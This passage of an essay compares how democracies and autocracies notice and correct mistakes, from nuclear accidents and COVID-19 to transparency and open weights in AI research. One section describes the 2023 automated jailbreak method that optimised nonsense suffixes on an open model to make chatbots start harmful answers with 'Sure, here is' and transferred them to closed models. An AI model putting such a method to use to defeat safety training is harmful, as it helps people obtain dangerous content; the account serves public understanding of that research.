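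On 29 September, less than two weeks before the Windscale fire, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a secret plutonium plant near Kyshtym in the Urals. Soviet authorities moved about 10,000 people out of the contaminated area over the next two years and told the public nothing. The exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev mentioned the accident in a British magazine in 1976, and the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed his story as rubbish. The Soviet government admitted the accident in 1989.

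A democracy that detects another country's accident does not always have a reason to reveal it. Documents that the Central Intelligence Agency released in 1977 under the Freedom of Information Act showed that it had known about the Kyshtym explosion for years and had not publicised it. Critics suspected that it had wanted to protect the American nuclear industry, but intelligence agencies routinely keep such knowledge secret to protect their sources, so the motive is uncertain. Sweden publicised Chernobyl's fallout because its officials had to explain radiation in their own country.

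The British public learned of the Windscale fire within about a day, while most Soviet citizens waited more than thirty years to hear about Kyshtym. But Britain also took about thirty years to disclose the inquiry into the fire's causes. Democracy seems to have made accidents much harder to hide than embarrassing explanations of them, at least where weapons were involved.

### Reactor design, secrecy and a sample of two

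Chernobyl did far more damage than Three Mile Island, but that is weak evidence of how well the two political systems correct mistakes. The American reactor stood inside a strong containment building. According to the Kemeny Commission, 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped in the first month, while the cooling system, the containment building and nearby tanks held about 22 million curies. That is less than one part in a million, whereas roughly half the iodine in the core escaped at Chernobyl. The free press played no part in that difference on the day, since the operators at Three Mile Island had already uncovered the core before any reporter knew of a problem.

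Someone could reply that democracy itself produced the better design. The Soviet planners who chose the RBMK for Chernobyl had ranked it worst of three options on engineering and economic grounds, and picked it largely because the equipment was easier to get. Until 1984, the Soviet body that supervised nuclear safety belonged to the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. The United States had a similar arrangement until 1974, when Congress ended it after years of criticism that one agency should not both promote and regulate nuclear power. An open debate about the RBMK might well have exposed its weaknesses. It is less clear that a containment building would have changed the outcome at Chernobyl. The Shteynberg commission thought there had not been enough research to tell.

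Military reactors in democracies suggest that democracy alone does not explain the difference in design. Britain's Windscale reactors had no containment building. Neither did the N Reactor at Hanford in Washington State, which produced electricity and plutonium for American bombs and ran until after Chernobyl. The ministry responsible for the RBMK also built the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons and brought its habits of secrecy to civilian power. Part of the apparent contrast between democracy and autocracy may therefore be a contrast between civilian and military engineering.

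A comparison within the Soviet Union avoids most of these problems. In 1986 Soviet officials blamed Chernobyl's operators, but in 1991 a Soviet commission put much more of the blame on the reactor's design. Investigators had known about the main defects since the first weeks after the accident, so later discoveries cannot explain the whole change. Between 1986 and 1991, Gorbachev loosened censorship, and in 1989 the country held its first partly competitive national elections in decades. Time and further research also helped, but the Soviet comparison is better evidence than the contrast with Pennsylvania that openness speeds disclosure.

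The two accidents provide almost no evidence about whether democracies are better at preventing accidents. Suppose that major accidents happen independently, and that each country averages 1.5 of them over some period. The chance that each has exactly one is about 11%. If the democracy instead averages one and the autocracy two, the chance is about 10%. These probabilities are so close that one accident in each country hardly helps distinguish equal risk from double the risk in the autocracy.

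Publishing the causes of an accident does not guarantee that others will learn from them. The Kemeny Commission's findings had been public for more than six years when Chernobyl exploded, but Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, wrote that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons about training operators or learning from earlier incidents.

Democracies can miss warnings even after such lessons. In 2008 the Tokyo Electric Power Company calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach its Fukushima Daiichi plant, whose defences were designed for less than 6 metres. The company asked for further study and did not build a higher wall. It gave the figure to Japan's regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami flooded the plant and three reactors melted down. The Japanese public learned of the calculation that August.

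## COVID-19 in China and in the democracies

Condoleezza Rice used COVID-19 as her example of how China would handle an AI failure. A new virus resembles an AI failure in some ways, since specialists notice it first and it can cross borders before most governments decide what to do. The pandemic also lasted long enough to show what governments hid in the first weeks and how they corrected later mistakes.

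### Wuhan, December 2019 and January 2020

The most careful chronology is in the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), the report of an inquiry that the World Health Organization (WHO) set up at its members' request. It praises doctors in Wuhan for quickly noticing a cluster of unusual pneumonia. On 30 December 2019 the city's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about the cases. The next morning a business publication reported one of the notices and Taiwanese health officials asked the WHO about it. That afternoon the commission announced 27 cases. The disclosure lag for the outbreak itself was therefore about a day, but the commission made its announcement only after the notice had reached the press.

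The authorities were much slower to admit how dangerous the disease was. Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, had shared a test report that mentioned SARS, a related virus that killed almost 800 people in 2002–03, and her hospital reprimanded her. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor there, passed the news to former classmates, and on 3 January police made him sign a statement that he had spread false rumours. State media had already announced that police had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours, a warning to other doctors to keep quiet. Li caught the virus and died on 7 February, aged 34. After a public outcry, investigators from Beijing found the police reprimand of Li improper, and the police withdrew it in March.

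The Independent Panel thinks there were signs by the end of December that the virus was probably spreading between people. Chinese experts confirmed this publicly only on 20 January. Wuhan reported no new cases for more than a week in between, while political congresses met in the city and the surrounding province. According to Associated Press' *China Confronts COVID 19* (2021), national leaders ordered preparations in mid-January while still playing the outbreak down in public. On 18 January a Wuhan neighbourhood went ahead with a banquet for 40,000 families. The government locked the city down on 23 January. The mayor estimated that five million people had left by then. He also said on state television that he had needed permission from higher authorities to release information about the disease.

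Chinese scientists had the virus's genome by 2 January. Other countries needed it to design tests and vaccines, but on 3 January the National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish anything about the virus without permission. A Shanghai laboratory published the genome on 11 January, before the authorities did. An Associated Press investigation, carried in South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*, attributed the delay largely to strict controls on information and competition within the public health system. It also reported that China took at least two more weeks to provide the case details the WHO needed. Moderna and US government scientists finalized the design of their vaccine two days after the genome was published.

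The Independent Panel's interim report, quoted in The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response*, concluded that Chinese authorities could have applied public health measures "more forcefully". The Panel did not try to assign blame or calculate how many deaths the delay caused. A 2020 modelling study in *Nature* by Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had imposed its restrictions a week earlier, and 95% fewer if it had imposed them three weeks earlier. These figures estimate the effect of earlier restrictions, and nobody can be sure that earlier disclosure would have led to them.

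China protested that critics were unfairly judging its actions from a time when its officials were still "understanding the unknown", as Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19* reported. That is a reasonable defence of its actions in December, but a poor one for the days before 20 January, when leaders were preparing for an epidemic they had not told the public about. It also does not explain why China went on restricting research into the virus's origins. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) described closed laboratories and Chinese researchers barred from leaving the country.

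### Seven weeks' notice

The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. The Independent Panel thinks the outbreak probably met the criteria by 22 January, so the WHO also delayed by about a week. But by the end of the month, governments had access to the virus's genome and knew that it spread between people and that China had locked down a city of more than ten million. Most still did little, and the panel called February 2020 "a lost month", according to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*. *How Taiwan, a non-WHO member, takes actions in response to COVID-19* (Su and Han, 2020) notes that Italy's recorded deaths passed China's on 19 March, seven weeks after the declaration.

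Newspapers in every democracy were covering the epidemic, so lack of information does not explain this. Britain's official inquiry concluded in November 2025 that locking down one week earlier in March 2020 would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July. In terms of the four steps, people had noticed the danger and made it known, but ministers were slow to decide.

Leaders in democracies also hid what they thought. On 7 February 2020 President Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in a recorded interview that the virus was deadlier than flu, while telling the public that it was under control. Americans did not hear the recording until September. But on 25 February Nancy Messonnier, a senior official at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, publicly warned them to expect severe disruption to daily life. Trump misled many people, but he could not stop others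 from contradicting him in the way that the authorities in Wuhan had silenced Li.

*The politics of COVID-19* (Landman and Smallman-Raynor, 2023) lists deaths reported up to June 2022. China reported about 1 death per 100,000 people, while the United States reported 306, Italy 282 and Britain 267. Some other democracies reported far lower rates, including Taiwan with 23, Japan with 25 and New Zealand with 27. Russia, an autocracy, reported 259. On average, the democracies on the list reported almost four times as many deaths per head as the autocracies.

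China's low toll in these years seems to have been largely genuine. Huang, Li and Yin (2023), in *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used web searches about mourning and funerals to estimate that China had about 1.48 million fewer deaths than normal between January 2020 and November 2022. This method is indirect, and another researcher, cited in *Sex- and age-specific differences in excess mortality in China*, estimated that China had more than four million extra deaths by the end of 2022. But that estimate compared deaths with the 2015–19 average, and deaths in an ageing country rise every year even without an epidemic.

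### The end of zero-COVID

China kept deaths low with its zero-COVID policy of mass testing, quarantine and local lockdowns. The policy became much harder to sustain after the more infectious Omicron variant appeared in late 2021. China had fully vaccinated a billion people by then, but its vaccines worked less well against Omicron. It never authorised foreign mRNA vaccines for its citizens, and in November 2022 only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster.

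The government had ample warning. In May 2022 a team led from Fudan University in Shanghai published a model in which an uncontrolled Omicron wave killed 1.55 million people, along with advice on how to reopen more safely. The same month, the head of the WHO called zero-COVID unsustainable, and censors removed his remarks from Chinese social media. Although Chinese scientists could publish the forecast, nobody in China could campaign against the policy, which the country's leader, Xi Jinping, personally backed.

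On 24 November ten people died in a fire in the city of Ürümqi. Many Chinese people believed that lockdown barriers had slowed the rescue, and protests spread to several cities. The government abandoned zero-COVID on 7 December. The protests may only have hastened the decision, because the virus was already escaping control and the government had eased some rules on 11 November. The change left hospitals and elderly people almost no time to prepare. By 19 January about nine in ten people in mainland China had been infected.

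China officially reported about 81,000 hospital deaths from COVID-19 between 9 December and 30 January. *Excess mortality in Mainland China* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the peer-reviewed estimates of the real toll. Four of these gave national figures, ranging from about 710,000 to 1.87 million excess deaths. All four carry a high risk of bias, because the researchers had no access to national death records and relied on web searches, obituaries or a survey. Two smaller studies used official registers. In one Shanghai town, 317 people died in two months when the researchers expected 125, and in one of the city's districts 20,990 died when they expected about 7,650. By contrast, a projection based on infection and death rates in South Korea put the national toll from the virus itself at 153,000.

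These estimates equal roughly 50 to 130 excess deaths per 100,000 people, less than half of what the United States had reported by June 2022. China probably had fewer deaths per person than the United States despite its badly managed exit, although the upper limit of the highest estimate, 4.4 million, would make the two rates about equal. Huang and colleagues calculate that China saved about 770,000 lives overall by delaying the surge. It could have saved many more by vaccinating its oldest citizens before it reopened.

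### Why reported deaths mislead

Governments define COVID-19 deaths differently. Some count only people who tested positive, so a country that tests little will report few deaths. Some count only deaths in hospital, or only those within a few weeks of a positive test. A government that wants a low figure can choose a narrow definition without falsifying data.

Researchers therefore prefer excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above the normal level. If 50,000 people usually die in a month and 62,000 die during an epidemic, the excess is 12,000. If the government reports 3,000 COVID-19 deaths, the other 9,000 are unexplained. Some may be heart patients who could not get treatment, so a gap does not prove dishonesty. The measure can also miss COVID-19 deaths, because social distancing almost eliminated flu for two winters and the drop in flu deaths offset some of them.

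In *Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?* (2022), Neumayer and Plümper, who also compared famine deaths in democracies and autocracies, used this gap to look for underreporting between March 2020 and December 2021. Their more reliable sample contained 93 countries that publish total deaths, and a larger one added 65 for which the WHO estimated some or all of the totals. They adjusted for reported infections, age, vaccination, income, the strictness of restrictions and the effectiveness of government. More democratic countries reported more COVID-19 deaths but did not have more excess deaths. In the 93-country sample, they had somewhat fewer excess deaths, though this result was only marginally significant.

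The clearest finding was that the most autocratic countries left 12.7 more deaths per 100,000 people per month out of their official count than the most democratic countries did. In a country of 50 million, that difference would amount to about 140,000 more uncounted deaths over the 22 months. Neumayer and Plümper give 57,150, which is the figure for nine months. Belarus was the most blatant case, never reporting more than 11 deaths in a day before August 2021.

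The adjustment for infections is questionable. Neumayer and Plümper compare countries as if they had equal numbers of infections, which gives a government no credit for keeping the virus out. The infection counts may also be wrong, since a government that hides deaths may hide infections too. *Association between democratic governance and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jain, Clarke and Beaney, 2022) adjusted instead for age, gender, wealth and access to health care, and still found lower excess mortality in stronger democracies across 78 countries up to September 2021. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues, 2024) found the same for 80 countries in 2020. But only 10 of the 80 were authoritarian, so the result may mostly reflect differences between good democracies and bad ones.

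Landman and Smallman-Raynor, who studied 155 countries in 2020 and 2021, disagree. They found that democracies did far worse on reported deaths, but that neither system had a simple advantage on excess deaths, because the worst results clustered in poor democracies and poor autocracies alike. Knutsen and Kolvani (2022), in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*, offer a possible explanation, that democracy reduces deaths mainly when the state can also carry out its policies. All these studies cast doubt on the idea that autocracies saved more lives. They are weaker evidence that democracies did, because the countries without good death records are disproportionately poor and autocratic.

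### Disclosure, action and reversal

People use COVID-19 to argue that democracies disclose mistakes, act on them and abandon failed policies sooner than autocracies do. The evidence is strongest for disclosure. Wuhan is only one case, but the larger gaps between official and excess deaths in autocracies also suggest that they disclose less. Neumayer and Plümper think this is because democratic politicians have less control over health statistics and are more likely to be caught misreporting them, not because they are more honest. New York's state government, for example, left thousands of residents who died in hospital out of its count of nursing-home deaths. In January 2021 the state's separately elected attorney general exposed the undercount, and the health department released fuller figures.

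The early response to COVID-19 counts against the claim that democracies act sooner. China locked down Wuhan three days after confirming that the virus spread between people, while Italy and Britain waited until March. Martín-Martín and colleagues cite a study of 156 countries in which the most democratic imposed the mildest restrictions during the first wave. Milder restrictions aren't always a mistake, since lockdowns also do harm, but delay in early 2020 led to many deaths. Democracies could still act quickly. Taiwan, where people remembered SARS well, began inspecting passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day it wrote to the WHO.

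Democracies did better than China at reversing policies, but not clearly better than autocracies in general. In September 2020 the British government rejected its scientists' advice to impose a short lockdown. The advice became public three weeks later, the leader of the opposition took it up the next day, and a lockdown began on 5 November. The correction took weeks, which was too slow for an epidemic, but China kept zero-COVID for seven months after the Fudan team's warning. New Zealand, which had also tried to eliminate the virus, announced in October 2021 that it would stop, more than a year before China did. But Vietnam, a one-party state, changed course the same month, and Singapore, which Landman and Smallman-Raynor class as an autocracy, had begun planning to live with the virus that June.

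China's slowness may therefore owe more to Xi's personal commitment to zero-COVID than to the absence of elections. Mao had similarly staked his authority on the Great Leap Forward. A leader in a democracy can be just as stubborn, but voters can replace him with a rival who promises to do the opposite. Replacing a leader does not guarantee a better result. Americans voted Trump out in November 2020, but more of them died of COVID-19 in 2021 than in 2020, although by then they had vaccines.

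## Open science and secrecy in AI research

The day after a Shanghai laboratory published the coronavirus genome in January 2020, the authorities closed the laboratory for "rectification", but scientists abroad already had the data they needed. Free inquiry can correct mistakes without elections, and a country may have either without the other. German universities led the world in chemistry before 1914, although German voters could not remove their government. Tennessee's elected legislature banned the teaching of human evolution in state schools in 1925 and kept the ban until 1967.

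### Merton's norms and Polanyi's republic

In 1942 the American sociologist Robert Merton described four norms of modern science. Scientists should treat their findings as common property ("communism"), judge claims without regard to the nationality or rank of the person who made them (universalism), not let personal gain decide what they report (disinterestedness), and examine every claim before accepting it (organised scepticism). Scientists often fall short of these norms, but the norms explain why a false result tends not to last, since other people can examine it and earn recognition by refuting it.

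In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) compared scientists to people assembling a jigsaw puzzle. If each helper takes a share of the pieces home, hardly any of those pieces will fit together. If they work in sight of one another, each can respond whenever someone else places a piece. Polanyi argued that published results let scientists coordinate in this way without anyone directing them. No scientist understands more than a tiny part of science, but each can judge work in neighbouring fields, so the authority of science lies "between scientists, not above them".

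Polanyi thought that central direction would bring science almost to a standstill. But he left research in industrial and government laboratories out of his argument, and companies now do most of the leading work on AI. They direct their researchers, keep many results secret and still make rapid progress. Since rapid progress evidently does not require openness, the case for openness in AI has to be that it helps catch mistakes.

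The public has no vote in Polanyi's republic of science. He wanted academic science to be free of outside control because the public cannot take part in discovery. Scientists who answer only to one another may be very good at exposing false claims and still overlook the harm that a true one does to other people. They can also be slow to recognize good work. Polanyi accepted that scientific opinion would sometimes suppress such work for a while, although he thought physicists had missed nothing in 1947 when they ignored a startling experiment by Lord Rayleigh in which they could find no fault.

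### Lysenko

Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, rejected genetics and claimed that plants could inherit traits their parents had acquired from the environment. His early patron Nikolai Vavilov, a leading plant geneticist, later denounced these ideas. Lysenko became president of the Soviet academy of agricultural sciences in 1938. Police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. At a meeting of the academy in August 1948, Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report, so disagreeing with him now meant disagreeing with the party. More than 3,000 biologists lost their jobs or were imprisoned in the campaign against genetics, and the state executed some of them.

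Soviet geneticists had noticed the mistake from the beginning but could not correct it, because they could no longer publish their evidence and the decision belonged to politicians. In 1955 about 300 scientists wrote to the Central Committee criticising Lysenko, which helped to force him out of the presidency the following year. Nikita Khrushchev restored him in 1961, and Lysenko lost his influence only after Khrushchev was ousted in 1964. The letter did not reach Soviet readers until *Pravda* published it in 1989. As Polanyi put it, the Soviets had stopped genetics research for twenty-five years.

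Soviet ideologues attacked relativity and quantum mechanics, but in 1949 the leadership dropped a planned conference to condemn both theories, probably because it needed an atomic bomb. China's leaders have similar reasons to protect AI research from ideology, at least when scientists are correcting technical errors rather than questioning a programme the leadership wants.

### What AI companies make public

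Merton's first norm requires scientists to share what they find. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much the developers of large general-purpose models disclose. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was 41, with IBM scoring 95 and the AI company xAI and the image generator Midjourney scoring 14 each. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba were in the middle, with an average of 36.

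The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) fell sharply, after rising from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. The latest scores are not really comparable with the earlier ones, because the researchers kept only 9 of their indicators unchanged and made many of the others stricter. The companies' cooperation is a better guide. Of the companies approached, 74% agreed to submit reports in 2024 and 30% in 2025. Some also stopped publishing facts they had published before. AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

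Companies are most secretive about what goes into their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each satisfied at most 3 of the 34 indicators on training data, computing power and other inputs. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model. If a model scores 90% on a mathematics test, outsiders often cannot tell whether it can do the mathematics or had seen the answers. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies keep quiet about data because of copyright lawsuits and about computing power because of competition, but neither reason has much to do with safety. IBM satisfied all 34 indicators, so disclosure is possible, though IBM sells mainly to businesses and has a smaller technical lead to protect.

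Companies publish some information that outsiders could never discover by testing a model. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes an Anthropic report on misuse of its products, including their use in a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Such reports are valuable, but Anthropic decides which cases to include, and readers cannot know what it left out. Published promises are easier to check. In July 2026, WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* reported that evaluators for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments. The evaluators could detect the changes because the companies had published the original commitments.

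### A flaw that outsiders found

In July 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions published an automatic method for defeating the safety training of chatbots. People had been tricking chatbots for months, but mostly with handwritten prompts. The researchers started with Vicuna, a chatbot with open weights, and added a string of meaningless characters to the end of each harmful request in a set. They used the weights to calculate which changes to the string would make Vicuna more likely to begin its answer with words such as "Sure, here is". After hundreds of rounds of changes, they had strings that worked on many requests.

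The researchers then tried the strings on closed models, whose weights they could not see. The strings worked about two thirds of the time on Google's PaLM 2, but only about 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. Scientists had used an open model to discover a weakness in closed ones, much as Polanyi would have hoped. They warned the companies before publishing, and the companies could quickly block those particular strings. But free inquiry had exposed the weakness without providing a general remedy, since anyone, including criminals, could use the published method to generate new strings.

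### Chinese open weights and American closed models

Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish the weights of several of the best open models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed. American companies also release open models, but these are generally weaker than their closed ones. This complicates the expectation that science is more open in a democracy.

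The transparency index shows that the two groups are secretive about different things. This table gives the share of the index's indicators on each subject that each company met for its flagship model in mid-2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | DeepSeek | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 25% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| Computing power | 0% | 0% | 11% | 44% | 11% |
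| Properties of the training data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Risks | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 80% | 80% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Monitoring after release | 57% | 71% | 43% | 0% | 0% |

The Chinese companies disclose more than the American ones about what they built, but less about what might go wrong with it. Open weights partly make up for this, because outsiders can look for the risks themselves. They can run as many tests as they like without the developer's permission, examine the network's internal workings, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, whereas a company can change or withdraw a closed model overnight.

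Outsiders can even repair their own copies of a model. DeepSeek's R1 model would not answer questions about the Tiananmen Square killings, in keeping with Chinese rules. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version it had retrained to answer them. Researchers abroad can therefore put politically forbidden questions to a Chinese model and publish its replies. Researchers in China would take a much greater risk by doing so, although they are best placed to ask the developer for an explanation.

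Weights alone do not show why a model behaves as it does. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of how developers document their training, distinguishes open-weight releases from fully open ones, which also give outsiders substantial access to the training code and to the training data or information about it. Without the data, a researcher who finds that a model is evasive about Taiwan may be unable to tell whether the developer trained it that way or left out the relevant books. Weights also do not reveal accidents inside the company or what a more capable unreleased model did in testing.

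Developers that release their models' weights are not always open about everything else. The index's five open-weight developers average about 50 points and its eight closed developers about 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for that entire lead. The other three open-weight developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, average only 30.

For scientists who want to study a powerful model directly, whether its developer releases the weights matters more than whether the developer is in a democracy. The advantage of a democracy is that scientists are free to publish their results and question the developer about them. American scientists can use that freedom when they study Chinese models, but they have much less access to the most capable American ones.

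### Security and vetted evaluators

The main argument for closed models is that anyone who can retrain a model to discuss Tiananmen can also retrain it to help make a nerve agent. A company that keeps its weights private can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse, and fix a fault for every user at once. This central control makes mistakes easier to reverse than openness does, but harder to notice and publicize.

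The argument for secrecy becomes stronger as models become more capable. In *AI #197*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes how the US government and companies including Google and Microsoft urged a rapid move to new encryption after recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. He thinks some unexpected AI capabilities could be terrifying, especially if American closed models did not have a large lead. A lead gives defenders time to repair software before attackers get a model of similar ability, but it does not protect anyone from the leading company's own mistakes.

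Keeping models secret for safety could also end most outside scrutiny. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models could be safely released. They were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, or whether to train them at all. If the companies kept such models to themselves, outsiders could not test the systems that most worried the developers.

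One compromise is to give access to a few vetted evaluators. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #192* that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has examined how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. Members of the public could not have done this, even with the model weights. OpenAI has since said that it will allow some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company.

How much it helps to give vetted teams access depends on the kind of flaw. Suppose five vetted teams work independently and each has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw. The chance that at least one finds it is about 83%. If the weights were public, a hundred researchers with a 3% chance each would find it about 95% of the time. But if the flaw is in the company's internal monitoring, the hundred researchers have no chance of finding it. The five teams would also do worse than 83% if they had similar training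 and ran similar tests.

Letting only vetted evaluators examine an AI system is a compromise between openness and secrecy. If the evaluators may not share details, one team cannot build on another's work or check it. A company that can end their access may also hear less bad news from them, as a dictator may from his advisers. The compromise preserves much of the value of free inquiry only if someone other than the company chooses the evaluators and they can publish criticism without the company's permission. They would still have to withhold some details, such as working instructions for an attack, but an independent body could decide which.

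### A secret national project

An elected government might decide that AI is too dangerous to publish or to leave to private companies, and build it in secret. The United States built the atomic bomb this way, and the Manhattan Project shows how such secrecy affects democratic correction.

In 1943 a Senate committee under Harry Truman, which was investigating waste in war production, asked about an enormous plant in Washington State that was part of the atomic bomb project. The Secretary of War asked Truman to drop the matter, and he did. Truman received a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945. Most members of Congress had voted to fund the bomb without knowing about it.

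Secrecy also hid dangers from the people doing the work. According to the physicist Richard Feynman, the army had told staff at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, as little as possible. They did not know that uranium dissolved in water can start a chain reaction in much smaller amounts than a bomb requires, and they were storing it unsafely. A visiting physicist from Los Alamos noticed the danger. Robert Oppenheimer, the Los Alamos director, insisted that the staff be told, so Feynman went to Oak Ridge and explained the physics, and the engineers redesigned the plant. The project corrected the mistake by relaxing its secrecy, and it was lucky that the right visitor came in time.

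Polanyi unintentionally gives another example. In January 1945 a BBC programme asked him and Bertrand Russell what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of any. He told the story to show that nobody can predict the uses of science. But thousands of people were already working on the atomic bomb, and because that work was secret, two of the best-informed men in Britain could not answer the question.

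A secret AI project in a democracy would have some advantages over one in an autocracy. Its scientists could resign without fearing for their lives, and opposition legislators might sit on a committee that knew about it. But only a few people could notice mistakes, and anyone who revealed them to the public could go to prison. Voters could still remove the government, but they wouldn't know what they were correcting. The error-correction argument therefore gives little support to a secret national project, even though it would formally be under democratic control.

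Publicly funded research can be open and free from political direction. Márta Fehér recalls Polanyi's comparison of scientists with judges, whom the king appoints and pays but who remain independent as long as the king is under the law. Switzerland's Apertus model is both publicly funded and open. It came first in *MÖVE* (2026), an assessment of AI models for the German public sector, with 38 points out of 42 for transparency. But Apertus is much less capable than the leading American models, so the Swiss had less reason to keep it secret.

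*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra 2026) describes a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that is nearly the opposite of a secret project. The United States and China would regulate advanced AI jointly. Researchers in each country could see all of the other's work and repeat its experiments, and the two governments could then agree to ban whatever looked too dangerous. Scientists in each country could look for the other's mistakes, but the United States would have to share the research behind the lead that Condoleezza Rice wants it to keep.

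## Harms that voters overlook

Scientists who are free to publish can show that something is harmful, but an elected government also needs a reason to act on their findings. Voters give it one when they can see the harm and know whom to blame. They are much less likely to do so when a disaster has not happened yet, or when the damage, like chronic hunger in India, is too gradual to make news. Some harms also fall on people who cannot vote.

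### Preparing for disasters

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether Americans reward presidents for preparing for natural disasters. They combined federal spending records for about 3,100 counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief meant spending after a disaster, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops. Preparedness meant work beforehand, such as flood control. Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings, disaster damage and the previous vote for the president's party.

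Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded spending on disaster relief, but they detected no reward for spending on preparedness. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. In a separate national calculation, they estimated that one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Governments spent accordingly, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

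Preparedness was nevertheless a very good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The margin of error for the first figure runs from about $1.60 to $13, so even the low end exceeds the dollar spent. An extra dollar would probably prevent less damage than the average one, since governments tend to start with the most urgent projects.

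Voters gave no more credit for preparedness projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, which suggests that they do not ignore preparedness just because its benefits arrive after a president has left office. They rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, but not relief that paid for shared needs such as clearing debris.

*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) models fully rational voters who would punish a politician for spending more on prevention. Voters do not know a politician's motives, so they may suspect that a new levee is really a favour to a contractor. In the model, voters keep re-electing leaders who they know are spending too little.

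Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, think that voters want prevention but rarely hear about it. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% favoured putting prevention ahead of relief, and 20% favoured the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also favoured prevention. The survey then described an imaginary governor who raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention gained the governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief. In referendums between 1990 and 2022, voters approved 9 of the 11 disaster-prevention measures that state legislatures put to them.

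Everyone in the survey was told what the governor had done, but most voters never learn how much their government spends on levees. People may therefore value prevention but not reward it at elections. If so, publicity should help, and some evidence suggests that it does. In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact involved residents and businesses in preparing 57 communities for disasters. Healy and Malhotra found that between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats' vote held up 1.9 points better in the counties involved than elsewhere, though the counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle whose damage the programme had helped to limit.

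### Leaded petrol

Petrol containing tetraethyl lead, which stops engines from knocking, went on sale in the United States in February 1923. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 workers making the additive at a New Jersey refinery became delirious, and several died. Kovarik, in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, counts at least 17 deaths among refinery workers and about 124 articles on the story in the New York daily papers between 1924 and 1926.

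Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, saw that the greater danger from leaded petrol was to the public. Mielke (2018) recounts in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* that Henderson warned in April 1925 that the poisoning would develop very gradually, and that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens".

The manufacturers suspended sales that May, but in 1926 the US Public Health Service found no immediate threat to the public, and sales resumed. Robert Kehoe, the industry's scientific spokesman, had offered to withdraw the product if anyone could show that it was actually dangerous. Critics therefore had to prove harm they could not measure, because, according to Mielke, no instrument before the 1940s could detect lead in small enough quantities.

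The industry also funded most of the research on lead and could stop scientists from publishing results it did not approve. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, say that the great majority of relevant studies before the early 1970s therefore favoured the industry. The press had exposed the deaths at the refinery, but it could not report how lead affected everyone else when scientists had not gathered the evidence or were not free to publish it.

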